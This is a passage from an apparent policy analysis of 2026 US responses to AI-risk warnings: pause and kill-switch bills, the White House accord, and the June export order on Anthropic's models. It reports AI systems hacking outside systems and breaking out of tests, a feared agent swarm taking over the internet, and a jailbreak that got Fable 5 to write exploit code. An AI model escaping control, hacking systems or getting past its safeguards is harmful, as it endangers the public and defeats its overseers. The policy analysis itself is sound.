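Each company earns one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 points. If both slowed down, each would get 3. If the government fines a company more than one point for racing, slowing down becomes the better choice for each of them.

But suppose a company that races alone gets a payoff of only 2.5, perhaps because it is also exposed to the danger it creates. It then prefers to slow down as long as its rival does. Fines are no longer needed if each company can be sure that the other is keeping its promise, and Amodei's evaluators could provide that assurance. Sanders and the coalition want penalties because they assume that the temptation to race is stronger.

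It is unclear which game describes the companies' situation. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would slow development of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, so a company can accept some delay without a law requiring it. But OpenAI released Astra the following month.

An agreement between competitors to slow development may also violate antitrust law, which generally forbids them to restrict output together. Amodei presumably had this in mind when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". A compulsory limit avoids this problem because the companies obey the government instead of making a deal.

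### Who benefits from a limit

A company that is ahead might like a rule that preserves its lead. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, accused Amodei of making the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei is completely sincere.

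Others have mixed motives too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and his company SpaceXAI both competes with Anthropic and rents data-centre capacity to it. It is harder to argue that Coxon was speaking for a rival, because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both. Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes his denial that his post was a "marketing stunt".

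It is easier to tell whom a proposed rule would restrict than to establish motives. Sanders's pause would require Anthropic to stop along with everyone else, and it would then need a federal charter to continue. This seems unlikely to benefit Anthropic, although a large company could probably get a charter more easily than a start-up.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, is a better reason for suspicion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act then before the House, and thought it arguably made it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. This criticism counts against the company more than against the warning. If insiders are right about the danger and their employer proposes a weak law, Congress has reason to write a stronger one.

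The insiders have also requested several different measures, so officials can choose among them. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, followed Amodei's essay by asking the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which is a security measure, and to require tests of models, with the power to block unsafe ones. The July letter, as Reece (2026) quotes it, mentioned buying time to "develop security measures" as well as to strengthen oversight.

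### What a halt would require

A halt on training needs a threshold, so that companies know which work is illegal. Sanders and Casar would set it at 10^25 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. As a rule of thumb,

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, reach that threshold in 29 days.

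The threshold in Sanders's bill, 10^25 operations, is low for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Joe Biden's reporting rule began at 10^26, ten times the bill's threshold. The pause would therefore cover many more models than the few most capable ones.

A fixed threshold for computing power also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company could stay just under the threshold two years after it was set and still train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. A threshold based on ability avoids this problem, but a company may learn what a model can do only after training it.

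The government would also have to verify compliance. Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But companies use similar chips to answer customers' questions, so an inspector can't tell from a data centre's power bill whether anyone is training a model there. The inspector would need records of what the chips were doing and someone able to interpret them. Amodei's evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished model, and he compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could check a halt as easily as a slower pace, at least at companies the government knows about.

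The last requirement is a condition for restarting. In Sanders's bill, the pause ends when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, which depends on how quickly officials work rather than on whether the models have become safer. If Congress didn't fund the department, or the Senate refused to confirm its leaders, the pause could last for years. A president who disliked the pause could hire people quickly, issue weak rules and end it before researchers had learned anything. The ban on superintelligence has no such condition, so only a new law could lift it.

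Alternatively, the restart could depend on evidence, for example that outside evaluators can detect when a model is deceiving them. This fits the purpose of a halt much better and gives companies a reason to fund the research, though it also gives them just as much reason to argue that a doubtful result is good enough.

### Whether the president could order a halt now

Roll Call reported that Trump argued against new rules on 14 September, writing, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" If he changed his mind, none of his main powers would be suited to halting AI training in the United States.

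The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The emergency must come wholly or substantially from abroad. Theft by Chinese spies would qualify, but an American company losing control of its own model in the United States would not obviously qualify. A president could point to foreign funds' investments in AI companies, but blocking an investment is very different from forbidding an engineer to train a model. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs, which makes it riskier to rely on the act for another very large power that Congress never mentioned.

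The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies directly to American companies, but Congress wrote it mainly to increase production. It lets the president require companies to fill defence orders first, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms. To slow AI training, a president might try to direct scarce chips or electricity to other uses. The president's lawyers would have to show that this promoted national defence, and the act restricts presidential control over ordinary civilian markets.

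Two other parts of the act could help, though less. Biden used its power to collect information to require companies to report their safety tests. The act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. This could allow the industry agreement that Amodei wants without a new law, though nobody seems to have tried it for a slowdown.

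Export controls do not apply to an American team training a commercial model in the United States. The government can also restrict Americans' support for certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, but those restrictions would not cover such a team either. An order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 could at most slow the work by keeping foreign staff off it.

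A president could claim that the danger justified acting anyway. Harry Truman made a similar claim in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A company ordered to stop training a model would quickly cite that case, though it might comply while the courts decided.

### What the bills would do

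By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The table lists six of the more important ones. It leaves out a draft by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who had not yet published the text.

| Bill | Main provisions | Enforcer | Limits training? | Limits release or use? |
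|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause at 10^25 operations; charters afterwards | New Department of AI | **Yes** | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Compulsory testing, including for loss of control | Energy Department | No | Yes |
| Lieu–Moran | A "kill switch" for powerful models; government shutdown orders | Department of Homeland Security | Not directly | Yes |
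| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation; power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department | No | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, with independent organisations doing the evaluations | Commerce Department | No | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside companies; binding standards; limits on the growth of capabilities; liability | Commerce Department | **Yes** | Yes |

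Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in its testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Hawley thinks the administration already does some of this informally and wants "a little more process around it".

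In response to the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The government could also order a shutdown or restrict a model (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A kill switch is useful once somebody notices a problem, but it works only on computers that the developer controls, so it would not stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

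The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since its sponsors introduced it in July, seven weeks after the discussion draft it was based on. *Congress moves at tech pace* considers that fast for Congress on any subject. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reports. This is a sensible answer to the worry that regulation would protect incumbents, because the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. The July version would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. But none of the three newest bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

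In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff explained why he wanted legislation. "We must heed their call," he wrote of the experts and executives who had issued warnings that week, and he praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. Yet his main bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval only before release rather than impose a halt.

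The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a veto over release would not have prevented it. The coalition cited such incidents when it asked for evaluation before internal use. Only the SAFE AI Act and Sanders's bill clearly give the government power over what a company does before it has a product.

The SAFE AI Act would do this without a fixed pause. Its sponsors, the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, announced their plans on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the bill, CAISI could limit "inputs to the development of frontier models" and the growth of their capabilities, so it could presumably cap the computing power used in a training run. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues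 think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so racing would cost them more even below the limits.

That month, Amodei (2026) came close to the same position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but Sanders would not leave that decision to the company.

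Most of these proposals could take effect too late by Amodei's own timetable. In September he thought a swarm of agents might become able to take over the internet between March and September 2027. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 January 2027, most of its provisions would not apply until July 2028. Until then, the government would have to rely mainly on the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to order a halt.

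## What happened after the September 2026 resignation

On the evening of Tuesday, 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Exactly three weeks later, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord, and a Republican senator stopped the Senate from passing a compulsory alternative. These three weeks are the closest thing to a test of the three views, because officials had both a famous warning and proposals of almost every strength to consider.

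### The posts and the reply

Coxon, who was 27, was leaving the AI industry altogether after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He expected their systems to hack anything, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources". He also wrote that the people building them earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

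Coxon also tried to explain why people who believe this carry on. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises his explanation that researchers see the hazards but expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak to counter the commercial pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop AI of this kind. This was the closest he came to asking the government for something, but it was far from a legislative proposal.

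Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to find a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and it covers a longer period than Coxon's, since the next decade runs to about 2036. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, confused the two periods by giving Hubinger's figure as the risk "this decade". Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so his reply was also an insider warning. It was harder for officials to dismiss than a warning from a researcher who has quit and may have a grievance, because a current employee has little to gain by telling the public that his employer has no plan.

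Fortune put the posts' reach at more than 100 million people overnight, and paddo counted 169 million views by 13 September. That was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024. X counts views, not people, and one person reading seven posts can produce several views, so the actual audience was probably much smaller.

Some powerful people agreed with Coxon, at least in part. Senator Bernie Sanders did so publicly on 9 September and promised a bill to pause AI development. Dario Amodei, Coxon's former boss, said he agreed with him "much more than I disagree", and on 12 September published his own case for a slower pace.

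### A Senate bill with no text

Three senators were already working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. On 10 September, less than two days after Coxon's posts, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

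Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, set out the terms, which came from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist in the talks and another person who knew about them. The draft had three main parts:

- Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
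- The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- The law would override state AI laws.

Under a duty of care, a company has to take reasonable steps, and an official or a judge decides afterwards whether it did. Congress does not have to specify which tests the company runs or how many guards it hires, as it would in a list of rules. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask companies for proof of those steps. A duty of care suits a technology that changes every few months, but a company may not know what the law requires until somebody accuses it of a violation.

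No bill text had been published as of 14 September, so some early reports were premature in calling the three senators co-sponsors. Senators become sponsors when they introduce a bill under their names. The details in the press were negotiating positions, and the senators had not settled how much power the bill would give the government.

The draft may also have been narrower than Coxon's warning. On X, Cruz said the work concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. He didn't mention AI systems that escape control, though a general duty to prevent catastrophes might well cover them.

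The momentum lasted about a day. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go, though it was still the most likely route to action that year. One dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz had said his committee might hold a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it, but he had already cancelled one before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

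Other members tried to get Congress to act faster. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes this as an unusual show of agreement between the parties.

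Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control themselves. He thought no broader bill had a chance before the midterm elections on 3 November, and probably not after them either. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that, by the morning of 16 September, Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterms.

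On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that there would be no committee action before the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that the talks were at a standstill and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Cruz told them he was frustrated and that a markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

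Public attention to Coxon's warning was at its height throughout these three weeks, so lack of interest cannot explain the failure. Timing was part of the reason, since members wanted to go home and campaign. But the senators had been negotiating since at least the summer and still disagreed about what the government should be able to do.

### From "hoax" to accord

Trump first responded by dismissing the warnings in his "hoax" posts of 14 September. Executives were asking for regulation and the president was turning them down, a reversal of the usual roles. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the executives' warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

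Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump had the AI executives to lunch at the White House. CBS News' *Trump, Johnson to meet with AI execs at White House* (2026) reported that the invitation came amid a growing debate over safety guardrails. After lunch, Trump took reporters' questions on the driveway for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people."

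That day he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of text and a page of signatures. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon was at the lunch, but Amazon was not one of the six. Each company committed itself to four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in some detail:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemicals. It also tries to ensure that they don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
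2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law may make sense "over time".

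The government cannot enforce any of the four layers, so a company can skip them all without paying a fine. Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor has no power to stop anything. The layers also don't limit speed or set a level of danger at which training must stop, so a company could follow all four and still race exactly as Coxon described.

Regulators that police deception could still act against a company that lied about its audits, but probably not against one that openly abandoned the accord.

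The fourth layer could matter to insiders. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story broke midway through Sam Altman's keynote at an OpenAI event, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If a company follows the accord, problems that its control staff and auditors report should reach directors even when executives would rather ignore them. That is better than having nowhere to go but X, but it does less for an employee like Coxon, who helped build the models and objected to the whole enterprise.

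People who signed or welcomed the accord disagreed about what it was. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who was still advising Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

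Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and asked Congress to put the new term into law. Coxon, Hubinger and Sanders all use "superintelligence" for something narrower than AI in general, but the government's term also covers a chatbot that helps people renew a passport. Whether or not Trump intended this, the change makes a proposal to ban superintelligence sound like a proposal to ban all AI.

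### Cruz blocks the Warner bill

Earlier the same Tuesday, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which skips the committee stage and the recorded vote. A single senator's objection blocks such a request, and Cruz objected.

Warner called his bill "as pared down as possible". It would have set up an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have had to do three things:

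- put safety plans in place
- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Under Trump's June order, by comparison, companies could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. The 45-day rule, like any review before release, would not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face. The reporting rule would have applied to an incident like that, and the board would have heard about it within a month.

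Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges", which probably means courts. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and warned Congress not to legislate hastily or in private.

The complaint about haste has some merit, because the bill did not yet have a number and Warner was asking the Senate to pass it without a committee hearing just before leaving town. The complaint about authority is harder to reconcile with the draft Cruz was negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar, which would let the government block a model outright. He may have thought a right to go to court made the difference. His argument about China is also hard to reconcile with that draft, because blocking an American model could slow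 the United States at least as much as a 45-day review. So despite his concern about China, Cruz had not rejected binding rules altogether, and he said he shared the concerns behind the warnings.

One objection shows very little about the views of the other 99 senators. Senators sometimes request unanimous consent they know they won't get, to force an opponent to object in public. Cruz's objection still mattered more than most senators' would have, because he chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department.

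Supporters of action disagreed widely that day about what to do. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested that the industry work out which self-imposed rules it could accept, perhaps leading to some sort of certification. Hawley argued in the *Washington Post* for compulsory testing before release. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety before the share price. Yet he told reporters that the Senate should come back before the election only if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and could otherwise wait for the lame-duck session.

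| | White House accord | Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | Warner bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Four layers of controls and audits | Duty of care to prevent catastrophes | Safety plans, early access and incident reports |
| Who checks | The company, its auditor and its board | In dispute | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Legal force | None | Binding, with a power to block releases | Binding standards |
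| Position at the end of September | Signed | No published text; talks at a standstill | Blocked by one objection |

Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing the AI safety bill. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner expected Congress to be away until after 3 November.

### October to early December

Trump had told reporters on the driveway that he was considering a board of his own, a group of ten people to police the safety of AI tools, and that he would soon name a new official to lead White House policy on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who might sit on the board, but its powers would matter more than its members. Warner's board would have written standards with the force of law, because Congress would have created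 it for that purpose. A president can appoint ten people to ask questions and publish opinions, but without a statute, a company could decline to answer them.

In December, the companies promised to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, which was more specific than anything in the September text. It also meant that the audits would take three months to begin. If Amodei was right in September that a disaster might be only 6 to 12 months away, hiring the auditors could use up as much as half of that time.

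Trump's position on cooperation with China shifted, but it is unclear by how much. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that he had turned down the idea despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Seven weeks later, in November, he announced "joint guardrails". This was a large change if he meant limits on what either country builds, but hardly a change if he meant the incident channel from September. His new vocabulary adds to the uncertainty, because his remarks about super intelligence may now refer to the system that Coxon fears or to ordinary software.

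Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, found that AI industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic majority in Congress even as the White House welcomed them. Democrats won both houses in November. Any bill the old Congress had not passed by early January would expire, so Warner and Sanders would have to reintroduce theirs.

### How much to credit to Coxon

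Coxon's warning was one of at least four pressures on the government that September. AI systems had broken out of tests over the summer, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for a slower pace, and an election was seven weeks away when Trump wrote his "hoax" posts. Coxon therefore does not deserve most of the credit for what happened after 8 September.

The Senate talks were already under way when Coxon published his posts. Cruz had cancelled a markup before August, and the first report of momentum came a day and a half after the posts, too soon for senators to have written a bipartisan bill in response. At most, Coxon made the senators hurry, and the talks stalled anyway.

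The accord's text suggests that the break-ins influenced it more than Coxon did. Its first layer includes a promise that models will not hack into systems in unintended ways, wording that Mascellino links to incidents Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Coxon's main fear was AI that improves itself, and none of the four layers limits that. The commitment to monitor alignment during training relates to his and Hubinger's concern, but Amodei and many others had been asking for work on alignment for years, so the commitment is weak evidence of Coxon's influence.

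The election can explain why Trump signed the accord when he did, exactly five weeks before the vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Republicans also faced local anger about data centres, which Trump defended at the signing. Holding a ceremony with famous executives let him show concern about safety without giving up the data centres. In Congress, however, the campaign gave members a reason to leave Washington before finishing a bill.

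Comparing September with July shows roughly what was new. In July more than 1,100 employees signed the letter about pacing AI development, and the Hugging Face break-in happened the same month. The government did not respond with an accord. It finished a testing framework in August, but Trump had ordered that before either event. A mass warning and a serious incident were therefore not enough by themselves to produce an accord, at least not within two months. By the end of September there was one. The new factors by then were Coxon's very large audience, the chief executives' public appeals, further disclosures of incidents and the approaching vote. They came too close together to separate their effects.

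Coxon's influence is easier to see outside the White House. Hubinger replied to him directly. Sanders introduced his bill two weeks after promising it, although he had probably begun drafting it earlier. Amodei agreed with Coxon by name. His essay gives other reasons for slowing down, so he may have planned to write it anyway. Still, staying silent would have been awkward for him once his own head of alignment science had publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone.

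If Coxon contributed to the accord, he most likely did so through the executives. On this account, his posts made it hard for them to keep their worries private, their appeals led reporters to ask the president about AI safety, and the president eventually responded by holding a ceremony. Each step is plausible, but only the first has much evidence behind it. Coxon can fairly claim that he helped make officials respond sooner and in public, but there is little sign that he shaped what they decided.

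### Where the outcome falls among the six responses

| Response | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | Trump's first reaction, on 14 September |
| Voluntary commitments | **Adopted:** the accord, followed by a promise to hire auditors |
| Disclosure and testing rules | Cruz blocked Warner's bill |
| Security measures | Anthropic's policy chief asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China; the accord had no commitment on chips or stolen weights |
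| Release restrictions | The Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft stalled; newer bills were before Congress |
| Halt on training | Sanders and Casar introduced a bill, which did not become law |

In fifteen days, Trump moved from dismissal to voluntary commitments, the second-weakest of the six responses. Rivalry with China cannot explain that move, because he argued for beating China before the accord and still rejected cooperation with it three days afterwards. The rivalry may help explain why he went no further than voluntary commitments.

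Neither Aschenbrenner nor Hendrycks would find much to support in the accord. Supporters of tighter security would have expected a warning about systems that can "hack anything" to lead to rules about who can obtain them, some of which the executive branch already had the authority to write. Instead, the companies promised the executive branch that they would monitor their own models more carefully. This at least addresses the possibility that a model misbehaves without being stolen, which security against theft does not. But the people Coxon accused of gambling would still decide whether to act on an auditor's bad findings in 2027.

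## Security measures and halts in the record so far

On 12 June 2026, three months before the White House settled for a voluntary accord, the administration told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner used its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The licence requirement was much stronger than the accord, and no resignation had prompted it. Rozenshtein called it the first time that the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

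### What prompted the June export order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws, and made Fable 5 public with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around such safeguards.

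According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon then told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks, and Jassy spoke to him that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

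According to a company source, officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Amazon's report was the trigger, but officials were already angry. A couple of weeks earlier, they had threatened Anthropic with export controls because it had given an earlier Mythos model to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Press accounts identified the organisation as SK Telecom, a South Korean company, which denied any link to the party. Anthropic withdrew the access. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before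 Fable 5 came out.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks wrote that it made a "cyber weapon" operable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. If so, the order did not keep this capability from Chinese hackers, who could get it from a Chinese model.

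Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios much the same after reading Amazon's report, but Anthropic had shared the report with her. The officials' best argument concerned future jailbreaks rather than this one. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The public would then have something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

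### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce had previously used against chip sales to China, and cited two legal provisions. The first regulates exports for military-intelligence use in listed countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. But his order covered foreigners from every country, and Harvard Law Review notes that he did not identify any military-intelligence use. The second provision lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

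Trump's Commerce Department had made the job harder in May 2025 by rescinding a Biden rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled exports. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) is a letter that two Democratic and two Republican House members sent to Lutnick on 18 June, with twelve questions about the order. The signers, who included the Republican Jay Obernolte, asked whether the department had followed the required public notice process, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide when to restore access. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that the model and its answers are "informational materials".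 Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle whether he had the power to impose them.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Officials gave no written conditions at first. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials also wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model.

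In the end they accepted less. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and found that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to named partners. In a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*.

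The controls on both models ended on 30 June. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power. None of these promises appears to carry its own penalty. Voluntary commitments thus replaced a compulsory restriction after 18 days, although Anthropic now knew that officials might restrict its models again if it disappointed them.

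### Whether the order touched training or depended on an insider

As its wording implied, the order did not halt training. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and the company trained its new classifier while the controls were in force. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 until the letter of 26 June and to Fable 5 until the controls ended on 30 June, which probably disrupted some research. By September Anthropic had released another flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, so any delay was short.

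No insider's testimony seems to have played a part either. Jassy was privately reporting a flaw in another company's product. His company, Amazon, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so he had good reason to keep quiet, which may have made him more believable. The nearest thing to an insider warning was Anthropic's insistence since April that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Officials took that claim seriously enough to use it as a threshold. One told Axios that they did not see other companies' models as national-security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

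Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing. Calls from Amazon and at least five other companies then led the administration to impose a licence requirement in about a day. This is good evidence that the administration can act on a danger it recognises despite its opposition to regulation. But Jassy could point to a named model and a demonstration, and Lutnick could use a power he already had. Coxon's warning about self-improving AI gave officials nothing comparable. They might have moved as quickly if an insider had shown them a model evading its makers' control, but that is untested.

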